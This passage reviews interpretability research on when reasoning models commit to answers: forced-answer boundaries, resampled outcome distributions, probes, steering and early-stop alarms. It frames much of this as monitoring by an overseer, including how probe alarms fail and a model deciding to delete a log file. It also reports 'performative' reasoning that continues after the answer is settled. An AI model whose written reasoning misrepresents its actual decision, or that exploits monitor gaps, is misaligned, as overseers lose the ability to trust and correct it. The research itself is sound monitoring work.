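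Many chains went through one or more temporary answers, or mid-guesses, before the boundary. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b gave these mid-guesses an average probability of 0.69. Chains with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as chains without them (688 tokens against 306). Separate chains for the same problem tended to share their mid-guesses, with a median overlap between two chains of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. Mid-guesses therefore seem to depend more on the problem than on chance variation between chains.

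After the boundary, confidence stayed above τ in every chain, yet the models often kept writing as if the question were still open. Sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about equally often before and after the boundary, so a reader can't use these words to tell whether the answer is still changing.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether text after the boundary affects the answer by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on harder competition problems, shifting each by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole chain and altered only numbers after the boundary. With 20% of the numbers altered, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs in the first condition and 95% in the second. With 50% altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. They conclude that reasoning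 after the boundary is epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

### Other explanations for the boundary

Every chain has a largest jump, so finding a boundary is not evidence of a sudden decision. If confidence rose from 0.1 to 0.9 in 20 nearly equal steps, one step would still be the largest, but it would barely exceed the next. The evidence for abruptness is the ratio of 4.6, and half of the chains have a lower ratio. Even an abrupt rise may not reflect a choice between options. In a mathematics problem, it may mark the sentence in which the model finishes a calculation and writes down the result, which it can then copy when forced to answer.

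The selection of chains also favours large jumps. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain in which the model already answered correctly without reasoning, and every chain in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The boundary positions therefore apply to problems that the model had to work through. Other tasks may differ. On two thirds of the forecasting questions in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, reasoning concentrated probability on the candidate that was already ahead. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

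A further filter removed chains in which another answer began with the same token as the final answer. In one model, for example, 420 and 49 both begin with the token "4". The filter removed about 9% of chains overall, but 57% of gemma-4-26B's chains on the competition problems.

Forcing an answer may itself cause a decision. A model that would have kept weighing two answers must give one when the researcher ends its reasoning, and the parity tasks show that it can do so with high confidence before working through any of the problem. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge this and call the added words a soft intervention. They also note that their method would miss a sentence that shifts substantial probability between answers without changing which one is most likely. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) addresses that gap by tracking the whole distribution over final answers during reasoning,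 in sixteen models on four benchmarks. It reports that the paths models take to their answers vary both between and within combinations of model and task.

The two conditions in the number-altering experiment also differ in more than the position of the errors. Errors before the boundary damage the only working the model has, while errors after it leave the original working intact, often with its result, so the model can copy the answer from there. A fairer comparison would keep the whole chain in both conditions and alter the same number of figures in each. The later text does have some effect, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

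In both conditions, the model also had to answer without further reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues planted errors, most forced answers were wrong, but nearly all the answers the model reached by continuing to reason were right. Altering numbers before the boundary may likewise make the forced answer wrong but leave the model able to recover if it keeps reasoning.

Finally, each chain is only one of many the model could have written. In another continuation from the same boundary, the model might have found a mistake and reached a different answer. A researcher has to sample more continuations to learn how often that happens.

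### Resampling the rest of the text

Sampling many continuations from one point gives an estimate of the outcome distribution, O. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to do this along a whole text. They used greedy decoding to have GPT-3.5 write a short answer with its reasoning. At each token position, they took up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5%, substituted each one and sampled 30 completions from it. A second model then extracted the final answers.

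A simple identity connects O at one token with O at the next. Let O_t(a) be the probability that the model ends in answer a, given the text up to token t. Let O_(t,w)(a) be the same probability once the model has written w as its next token. Exactly one token comes next, so the law of total probability gives

O_t(a) = Σ_w p(w | text so far) × O_(t,w)(a)

The current value of O is therefore the average of its possible values after the next token, weighted by the probability of each token. Bigelow and colleagues compute their estimates this way. Suppose a model is deciding whether to delete the log file, and its next word is "Delete" with probability 0.6 or "But" with probability 0.4. After "Delete", the model deletes the file in 90% of continuations, and after "But", in 20%. O for deletion is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. After the next word, O will either rise to 0.9 or fall to 0.2,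 but the expected change is zero.

A high O therefore limits how often the outcome can still change. Suppose O for deletion is 0.97, which is 0.03 below certainty. Any next token that lowers O to 0.5 or less puts it at least 0.5 below certainty. The combined probability of such tokens is at most 0.03/0.5, or 6%, because otherwise the average O after the next token would be below 0.97. A standard theorem about martingales shows that the probability of O ever falling to 0.5 or less in the rest of the text is also at most 6%. F has no such limit. In the parity tasks, it started above 0.88 for an answer that turned out wrong about half the time.

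The identity also means that no decoder can predict the final answer better, on average, than O does. A model's activations depend only on the text so far, and if the model samples its words, neither the activations nor the text contains any information about the random draws still to come. In the example, when the probability of deletion is 0.62, the model has no committed plan, and even a perfect decoder that predicted deletion would be wrong in 38% of cases.

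All of this holds only if the model samples the text in the same way as the continuations. Greedy decoding breaks the rule because it always takes the most probable token. In the example, the model would write "Delete" every time, and O would predictably rise from 0.62 to 0.9. Bigelow and colleagues decoded their main texts greedily, so part of the movement of O along those texts may come from the decoding method.

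*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the averaging property to the beliefs that models form by reasoning or debating. A rational reasoner's starting belief should not predict which way that belief will change. The method fits a line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief, and treats a nonzero slope as a sign of entrenchment. Stated beliefs need not have the averaging property, whereas O has it by definition, however poor the reasoning is.

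For each text, Bigelow and colleagues compared a statistical model with no sudden change against models with at least one, rather than simply taking the largest jump in O. They counted a change only if the evidence favoured it by more than nine to one. With 30 questions per task, they found changes in 0% of texts about coin flips, 27% to 43% of texts about mathematics and general knowledge, and 63% of texts that joined the last letters of four names. In six of the seven tasks, the test found no change in more than half of the texts.

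Where O did change suddenly, the cause was sometimes a single token. One question required the model to first identify an actress born on a certain date. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia" as the first name, and almost every continuation after that ended in Mia Sara, which is wrong. If it had written "Robin" instead, most continuations would have ended differently. Before that token the outcome was still open, so an observer looking for a committed plan could only have reported the probability of each answer. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may decide what to say as it goes along, unlike a person who has planned a sentence. Their evidence comes from brief reasoning by one model, and newer reasoning models, which check and revise their work, may behave differently.

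The main obstacle to resampling is the amount of computation it requires. Each text in this experiment took about a million tokens, and *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* also lists computation as its main limitation. The estimates are also rough. With 30 completions, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points when two answers are equally likely. Resampling is therefore better suited to checking a measure that needs less computation on selected texts than to monitoring a model as it works.

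### Changing moves and steady beliefs

The studies described so far mostly concern questions with a right answer. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) applies the forced-answer method to actions. In its experiment, gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid written as text. At each turn, the model received the complete grid, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down.

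The researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, usually about 20 tokens apart, and read the probabilities of the four moves. This gave 98,310 readings from 1,276 decisions. They defined commitment as the earliest reading after which the preferred move never changes, however small its lead. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed 6.0 times on average before commitment. In the median decision, 50.6% of the reasoning, about 520 tokens, came after commitment.

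Even at readings where the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move changed at least once afterwards in 8.9% of cases. The chance of a switch by the next reading fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last.

Okcu and colleagues therefore describe the preference as settling gradually, whereas Scalena and colleagues found a sudden jump in the same model. The two studies used different tasks and different measurements. A curve averaged over decisions that settle at different times looks smooth even if each decision settles suddenly, as happened with the clicks' influence on the rats. Averaging can't explain the six switches per decision, though some may have been between nearly tied moves. In a subset of 46 decisions, about half of the 682 switches were between two optimal moves or between two suboptimal ones.

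The model's starting preferences also affect the commitment time. Before any reasoning, "right" had an average probability of 0.66 in decisions that ended in a move to the right, while "up" and "down" each had only 0.14 in decisions that ended in those moves. Moves to the right also settled earliest, at 39% of the way through the reasoning, compared with 61% for moves down. Some early commitments may therefore be initial biases that the reasoning did not overturn. The model committed before mentioning a possible move in only 37% of decisions. In the 753 decisions where it clearly announced its choice, the preferred move was stable a median of 523 tokens before the announcement.

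A single sentence could still reverse a strong preference. Okcu and colleagues inserted one in which the model claimed to have rechecked the grid and named its second-favourite move as correct. The forced answer switched to that move in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. These figures may again overstate how often the model would have changed its actual move, because it had to answer immediately after the insertion.

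Edits to the activations had much less effect. They covered the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a decoder could detect how committed the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. Replacing all the activations at one layer for those tokens with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

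Patterns in the activations did change when the preferred move changed. Okcu and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence and sorted the results into 12 clusters, without using any information about the moves. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model committed, but only 5.9% of control sentences from similar positions in the same decisions. Four clusters were 1.3 to 1.65 times as common at switches as expected by chance. All four were more common whether the new move was better or worse, so they seem to mark revision in general rather than the correction of errors. A two-stage readout needs this kind of signal, which concerns whether the preference is changing rather than which move is ahead. But most commitments fell outside the most distinctive cluster, and the analysis did not test whether the clusters predict later switches when confidence is equal.

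Okcu and colleagues compared the preferred move with what the model believed about the grid by asking it six questions at successive points in the reasoning: whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They asked these on separate copies of the text. The answers were 82.8% correct before commitment and 83.0% afterwards. An answer changed between right and wrong at only 14 of the 682 switches. In 66 of the 161 switches from an optimal to a suboptimal move, all six answers were correct before and after the switch.

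This is less surprising than it sounds, because the model had the whole grid in view throughout. It had little to discover about the walls next to it, but it did have to work out the best route, and none of the six questions were about the route. Still, adding the answers to measures of confidence and progress improved forecasts of whether the model would abandon an optimal move within the next three sentences.

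The belief-action gap of the paper's title is a number, R. It combines a decoder's probabilities for the state of the game with a value g for each state, which the researchers infer from the model's own choices:

R = max_a′ E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after the chosen move)]

E is the average over the possible states given by the decoder. In an example constructed for the paper, the chosen move is worth 2.47 and the best available move 3.95, so R, the difference, is 1.48. Across 3,194 decisions, mean R fell from 0.467 for moves forced before any reasoning to 0.268 for moves chosen after it. The decoded state became less certain over the same interval, so a clearer decoded picture of the grid does not explain the improvement. The size of the drop in R is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random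 guessing among four moves.

The model's beliefs and actions differed most clearly in three decisions where it tried to walk into a wall. When Okcu and colleagues asked it about that direction, it correctly answered each time that the way was blocked. The question may have drawn out information that the model had not used when it chose its move.

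## Decoding the favoured answer and its finality from activations

Asking a model a question partway through its reasoning can change what it does next, and resampling a single short text can take a million tokens. A probe avoids both problems because it works on activations that the model computes anyway. One probe for the favoured answer and another for its finality would let an observer follow both while the model is still reasoning. Researchers still need interruptions or resampling to label most of the probes' training data, so a probe can inherit the faults of those methods.

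### Linear probes and attention probes

A linear probe takes the activations h at one token and one layer, computes a score for each answer a, and turns the scores into probabilities:

s(a) = w_a · h + b_a

P(a) = e^s(a) / Σ_b e^s(b)

Training adjusts the weights w and b to make the labelled answer as probable as possible, so the choice of label determines what the probe measures. A probe trained on the answer the model would give when stopped estimates the forced-answer distribution, F. If the label is instead the answer the run ended with, the best possible probe gives the outcome distribution, O, because each run's final answer is one random draw from O.

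*Reasoning Theater* uses the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers recorded activations at every token and layer, trained one probe per layer and reported the best layer. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,280 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects that mostly test recall, and held out 528 questions for testing.

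A linear probe almost completely failed at this. Averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's responses, it named the final answer 32% of the time, when chance was about 28%. The paper's explanation is that the answer shows up only at certain tokens, so a probe that reads one arbitrary token usually misses it. An attention probe gets around this by combining all the tokens so far. In its simplest form, it learns a vector q that picks out informative tokens and a matrix V that extracts what they contain:

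α_j = e^(q·h_j) / Σ_k e^(q·h_k)

c = Σ_j α_j V h_j

It then scores the answers from c instead of h. If one token has a q·h of 6 and a hundred others have 0, that token gets 403/503, or 80%, of the total weight. The researchers cut the training responses at random points so that the probe would work on responses of any length. The probe reached 88% on the same test.

A more powerful probe might work out the answer itself from what the activations contain about the question. As a control, the researchers trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. They conclude that the real probe reads out information that is already there. But no probe can predict random labels for new questions, however much computation it does, so this control doesn't rule out that the real probe works out the answer itself. A more informative control would train the same probe on the activations of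 a different model that reads the same text, because whatever that probe recovers doesn't depend on the first model's internal state.

### Easy recall and hard questions

On MMLU-Redux, the attention probe was accurate from the beginning of the reasoning. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, its confidence in the eventual answer was at least 90% throughout. In response to a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed above 90% for the same answer.

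For comparison, the researchers had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and name the answer the reasoning was heading for. This text monitor lagged well behind the probe on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answer and the monitor all started near chance and improved gradually. *Reasoning Theater* calls the MMLU-Redux pattern performative reasoning, because the text continues as if the question were open, and the GPQA-Diamond pattern genuine reasoning.

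The paper measures the contrast by how differently the probe and the monitor gain accuracy as the text grows, with zero meaning they improve at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value falls from 0.417 on MMLU-Redux to 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it falls only from 0.435 to 0.227, so the difference between easy and hard questions is much less clear. The monitor also had instructions to abstain unless the text gave a clear sign, while the probe always had to pick one of the four answers, which probably makes the text look less revealing than it is.

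The probe was trained only on MMLU-Redux, so some of its low early accuracy on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions could be a failure to transfer. Its average accuracy on those questions was 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for gpt-oss-120b, and further training on 19 of them made almost no difference. The forced answers need no training and show the same contrast, so I wouldn't expect that contrast to disappear with a better probe.

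Average probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux also rose with model size among the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion, probably because larger models can answer more of the questions outright. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, the forced answer became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, but the probe did not. The paper suggests that a forced answer may depend too heavily on the calculation in progress. Training a probe on final answers does not encourage this, which is one way F and O can differ.

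Visible signs of rethinking in a response are a weak guide to what the probe finds. In DeepSeek-R1 responses where the probe was confident throughout, 2.0% of paragraphs contained a reconsideration, a realisation or a correction, compared with 4.5% in its other responses. That ratio of about two to one does not support the abstract's claim that such passages occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. The passages tended to come after these shifts for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux but before them for gpt-oss-120b, and the pattern changed with the size of the time window.

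In another example, the question was what a print statement would output in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the answer correct for Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. The 90% confidence therefore did not mean that the model had committed to its earlier answer.

A sound probe can make that mistake. Its confidence was well calibrated for DeepSeek-R1, so about one in ten answers it rates at 90% should turn out not to be the final one. But the probe estimates only O, so an observer also needs F to know how strongly the model favours the answer now.

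### Predicting the outcome distribution

The final answer of one run is a noisy label for O. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (*Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, 2025) instead trained linear probes to predict O, which they estimated at each token with the resampling method of Bigelow and colleagues. They used Llama-3.2 3B Instruct on ten multiple-choice algebra word problems. They also ran the control described above by training a second probe on the activations of Gemma-2 2B as it processed Llama's text.

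The study measures each probe's loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution O and the probe's prediction P, Σ O(a) log(O(a)/P(a)), where zero is a perfect match. At layer 8, the probe on Llama's own activations had a loss of 0.11 and the probe on Gemma's had 0.19. For example, if the true probabilities of two answers are 80% and 20%, predicting 58% and 42% gives a loss of 0.11, and predicting an even split gives 0.19. In the experiment, always predicting equal probabilities for all the answers gave a loss of 1.53. Most of what the probes could predict was therefore available from the text, and Llama's own state added a smaller amount.

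Even that amount is uncertain. Zur and colleagues presented the work as a workshop poster. The held-out data appear to be other tokens from the same ten texts, and neighbouring tokens usually have nearly the same O, so a probe can do well by learning each text. Both probes had this advantage, but Llama is the larger model, and its activations may simply contain more information about the text.

Zur and colleagues also asked whether a model becomes harder to steer once the outcome is settled. To build a steering direction for an answer, they took the average activations of 500 runs that ended in that answer and subtracted the average of 500 that didn't. They added this direction from a given token onwards, sampled ten continuations, and measured how far the share ending in the chosen answer exceeded the share expected without steering. In one problem about the sale of a book, the correct answer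 was a 3% profit. Steering towards it worked fairly often until the model wrote "loss", when both the probability of that answer and the success of steering fell to almost nothing. Across positions, the two correlated at 0.57 on a logarithmic scale.

Steering stops working when the model has settled, but this is weak evidence of commitment because the same pattern would appear if steering had a constant effect on the odds. Suppose steering always multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 2.7. An answer at 50% then rises to 73%, while an answer at 1% rises to less than 3%. Steering would succeed less often as the answer became less probable, even if the model had not become more resistant. The correlation therefore adds little to what O already showed.

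In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with separate prompts for training and evaluation. They studied four reasoning models and six behaviours, including whether a model refuses a request, obeys an instruction hidden in its input, or sides with a user who is in the wrong. After each sentence, they sampled ten continuations and recorded the share in which the behaviour occurred. A linear probe then predicted this share from middle-layer activations at the end of the sentence.

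The predictions were typically off by 0.1 to 0.2 for these three behaviours, and by 0.2 to 0.3 for three others tested with multiple-choice questions. The probe identified the more likely outcome in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour, and in over 70% for 20 of the 24 combinations. Part of the error comes from the labels, which are shares in only ten continuations. When both outcomes are equally likely, that share misses the true value by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect probe would appear to be off by that much.

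How well a probe predicts depends heavily on which tokens it is trained on. Kortukov and colleagues trained an otherwise identical probe only on activations from the final answer, where the text already shows whether the model refused or complied. It was much worse at predicting the outcome from earlier reasoning, although the gap narrowed towards the end. They distinguish detection features, which respond to behaviour already in the text, from prediction features, which indicate what will follow. For the model that is clearing disk space, a probe trained on completed deletions might mainly detect that the text describes a deletion, so an overseer who wants a warning needs a probe trained on the reasoning before the command.

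### A probe for mid-guesses and final guesses

The probe in Scalena and colleagues comes closest to reading finality directly. It classifies each sentence as no-guess, mid-guess or final-guess, using the labels from their forced answers, but doesn't identify the favoured answer. Because the labels don't specify an answer, the probe can work on open-ended problems without learning a separate direction for every possible number.

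The probe reads the activations at the last token of each sentence. It uses an attention step like the one above to combine the activations from a window of recent sentences, then adds those from the current sentence separately. It uses nothing from later in the text, so it can run while the model is writing. The researchers trained it on half of the chains from the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems and kept all chains for the same question in the same split. Later layers generally gave the best results, and the last token of a sentence was more informative than the average over its tokens.

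An alarm goes off when the probe predicts final-guess for two sentences in a row. The table compares when the alarm goes off with the commitment boundary, the sentence with the largest jump in confidence. The probe was not trained on any of the other tasks, which are harder mathematics problems, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Test | Detected | Fired early | Missed | Exact hit | Median delay (share of reasoning) |
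|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Other tasks | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 20–23% | 3–23% |
| gemma-4-26B | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| gemma-4-26B | Other tasks | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 0–7% | 25–36% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Other tasks | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 4–25% | 5–47% |

The detection rates overstate how well the probe finds the boundary. Scalena and colleagues describe a detection as an alarm at the boundary or within two sentences of it, but the median delays of 19% or 30% of the reasoning seem too long for that. The rate seems to include every alarm after the boundary, however late. If so, a probe that always fired on the last sentence would score 100%. The exact hits and delays are more informative, and they show that the probe rarely finds the boundary itself.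 The results for gemma-4-26B on MATH-500 are also in doubt, because an appendix gives 95% detected, 5% early and none missed for the selected probe.

Early, missed and late alarms cause different problems for an overseer watching for a decision. If the alarm goes off before the model's choice between deleting and compressing the log file is final, the overseer may stop a run that would have ended in harmless compression, or wrongly conclude that it is too late for a warning to work. A missed alarm leaves the overseer thinking the choice is still open after the model has settled on deletion. A late alarm leaves the same false impression until it goes off, which may be after the command has run. In some of the transfer tests, about one alarm in five was early, which is a lot if the overseer acts on each one.

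An early alarm can still be right about the answer. A sentence can be labelled a final-guess before the largest jump, even if the answer changes in between. The probe is therefore trained to detect that the current answer matches the final one, which is slightly weaker than detecting that the answer will no longer change.

Stopping the reasoning when a final guess is predicted shows how much these errors matter in practice. With the full chain of thought, accuracy on MATH-500 was 80%. Stopping at the first such prediction kept 89% of that accuracy (about 71% of problems solved) and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five predictions in a row kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, and stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens. The abstract calls the effect on performance negligible, which fits the results for waiting for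 five predictions but not the others.

Early stopping also works with a probe that decodes only the favoured answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the attention probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. Successful early stopping therefore isn't evidence that a probe detects finality separately from confidence.

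### Confidence, position and correctness

Confidence is the most obvious confound for the three-way probe. The no-guess label is defined by low confidence, and a final-guess probably has higher confidence than a mid-guess on average, since confidence jumps at the boundary and then stays high. A probe that had learned only confidence could therefore classify many sentences correctly. Activations do seem to contain information about confidence. *U-Space* (2026) reports directions for several kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity and incompleteness. Adding the ambiguity direction during reasoning made a model less confident in the targeted passage.

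The probe could also be using position in the text, since final guesses come late. Partly for this reason, Scalena and colleagues limited it to a window of recent sentences. They also compared it with stopping every chain after a fixed share of its length, which lost more accuracy for the same saving. So the probe uses something that varies between chains, but that could still be a cue in the text, such as a sentence that states a result. A probe trained on another model's activations, as in the Llama experiment, would show how much can be decoded from the text alone.

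Zhang and colleagues tried to separate preference from position in their short five-line answers. They trained an encoder to compress each hidden state into two small sets of numbers, u and v, with u meant to carry δ, the log-odds between yes and no, and v the position in the template. New probes predicted δ better from u than from v, and position better from v than from u. This held across repeated training runs when the researchers pooled several prompt formats, and the effect disappeared when they shuffled the training labels. Separation was harder within a single format.

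The result shows that a decoder for δ doesn't read only position. It doesn't show that the model stores δ and position separately, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim this. The result also concerns only which answer is ahead, not whether that answer is final. Finality depends almost by definition on how far the reasoning has progressed, so it may be much harder to separate from position. The same method could be applied to finality by training u on whether the current answer lasts.

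Correctness is harder to rule out as an explanation, because of how the training chains were chosen. Scalena and colleagues kept only chains in which reasoning made the model much more confident in the correct answer. In nearly all of these chains, the final answer must be correct, so mid-guesses are mostly wrong and final guesses mostly right. They define final guesses by the model's own answer and argue that this keeps correctness out of the measurement, but a probe that detected whether the current answer is right would get nearly the same score.

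Such a probe is plausible. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* summarises how a model's uncertainty changes over a chain of thought, using features such as the slope. Across five models and two sets of reasoning problems, these features predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of up to 0.807. Confidence, position and correctness are therefore linked, and controlling for one does not rule out the others. The simplest check on correctness is to test the finality probe on chains that end in a wrong answer. If it reads finality, it should still fire when the model settles on that answer.

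A probe can also depend on the format of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained ridge regressions, which are linear probes with a penalty on large weights, to predict δ from the activations at layer 21. Within a single format, predictions correlated with the true values at 0.93 to 0.96. When they trained on the other formats and tested on a reworded prompt with new line labels, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. The variance explained fell from about 90% to between 14% and 19%.

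A probe trained on all the formats together did well, so the information was still there, but it lay along different directions in different formats. Adjusting the mean and scale of the activations didn't fix the problem. Changing only the answer words did less damage. Scalena and colleagues' probe seems to transfer better, perhaps because "this answer is final" is more general than "the answer is yes". But their mathematics, logic and science problems all used a similar answer format, and the lenient detection rate doesn't show which alarms came late. A developer would have to test such a probe on an agent's own prompts and tools before relying on it to monitor that agent.

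### Comparing guesses at equal confidence

Scalena and colleagues don't report a matched-confidence test of their probe, and their overall results can't substitute for one. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.95 at 500 interruption points, where 475 of its preferences last, and 0.60 at another 500, where 150 last. A probe that outputs only confidence ranks a random lasting preference above a random temporary one 85% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either group, it gives every point the same score, so it does no better than chance.

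The comparison needs many confident mid-guesses, and some of the existing data may provide them. In gpt-oss-20b, confident mid-guesses cluster near the boundary, and there are very few on the harder mathematics problems. Mid-guesses in gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-14B stay confident over more of the early reasoning. On the logic puzzles, most sentences that aren't final guesses still count as mid-guesses under a much stricter confidence threshold. I would start there, and include the chains that end in wrong answers.

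A label from one chain depends partly on chance, so researchers should also sample continuations from each interruption point, as Kortukov and colleagues did for behaviours, and label the point with the share that end in the currently favoured answer. With 50 continuations per point instead of the ten in that study, the 95% margin of error on that share would be at most 14 percentage points.

The researcher should match the points on confidence, position and whether the current answer is correct. Where possible, the matching should use all of F, because an answer at 0.60 with a rival at 0.38 may be less secure than one at 0.60 with many weak rivals. A probe on another model's activations would give a baseline for what can be predicted from the text alone. Testing on problems and prompt formats not seen in training would show whether the probe had learned a general sign of finality or patterns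 specific to one task.

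## Decisions readable before reasoning begins, and attempts to change them

Two research groups have found that a probe applied to a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, can often predict what the model will choose. At that point, the prediction can depend only on the question and what the model computed while reading it. Both groups then tried to change the choice by editing the activations.

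### A yes or no at the last token of the prompt

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models follow instructions and can write out steps, but they aren't reasoning models. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended in "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations x at the colon.

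The probe needs only two averages. Using 500 training questions per task, the researchers averaged the activations at the colon over the questions that the model went on to answer with "yes" (μ_yes), and did the same for "no" (μ_no). The difference between the averages is a direction, w, and a new question's score is the cosine of the angle between its activations and w:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

s(x) = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

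Suppose activations had only two numbers, with μ_yes = (3, 1) and μ_no = (1, 1), so that w = (2, 0). A question with activations (2.8, 0.5) scores 0.98 and one with (1.2, 1.1) scores 0.74, so the probe ranks the first as more likely to end in "yes". Cox and colleagues report the quality of this ranking as an AUC (also called AUROC), which is the probability that a random question answered "yes" scores higher than a random one answered "no". An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

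On 500 test questions per task, the AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The table gives the range over the five models. Its last two columns show results from an experiment in which the researchers took 50 correct runs per combination and either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or altered it slightly so that it implied the opposite answer.

| Task | AUC at the colon | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed without the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
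|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | −10 to +12 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | −1 to +3 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | +7 to +11 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0 to +24 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe predicts the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. The smaller Gemma model got 77% of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have an AUC of about 0.77 if the errors fell evenly on both answers. The probe's AUC was 0.997. The model sampled its words randomly, so an AUC this high is possible only if the question almost always determined the model's answer.

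On the anachronism questions, the forced answer and the usual outcome mostly agree, which meets the weaker grade of commitment. But wrong reasoning overturned more than half of these answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe the answers as formed early but defeasible, meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn them. Their models seem to have answered right after the altered reasoning, and forcing an answer that soon tends to overstate how much a model would really change.

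Cox and colleagues suggest that the AUC is low in logical deduction because the model works these answers out during the reasoning, which fits the larger gain in accuracy. But the smaller Gemma model kept 98% of its correct answers without the reasoning, despite an AUC of 0.69. The probe may have missed an answer that was already there, or the model may give one answer to most of these questions, whether or not it reasons.

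### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model generated:

x̃ = x + αw

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers steered the model only on questions it had answered correctly, always towards the wrong answer. As a control, they added a random direction of the same length at right angles to w. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) says that an earlier version of the paper reported flips in over half of cases. The revised version says only that steering often flips the answer.

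Steering along w flipped more answers than steering along a random direction in every combination. The random direction's flip rate tended to level off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers, so a 50% flip rate alone is not evidence of control. The gap between the two directions was widest in the two largest models, mainly because the random direction affected them less.

The steered models' faulty reasoning included confabulation and non-entailment. In confabulation, the model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a sports question, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Another model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called that same statement implausible.

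Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning, since the model has to choose a falsehood that fits. But when a language model classified a random sample of 200 steered responses, it labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as hallucination, meaning that the premises were false and the conclusion still didn't follow. (It gave the same label on a second pass in 81.5% of cases.) More than half of the sampled flips came with incoherent reasoning, so at least some of the steering worked by damaging the steered model's reasoning in general.

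The researchers were still adding w when the model wrote its final answer, so non-entailment may only mean that the steering pushed the model towards one answer token, rather than that the answer bypasses the written reasoning. They acknowledge this and propose stopping the steering before the answer to find out.

### Reading a tool call before the reasoning

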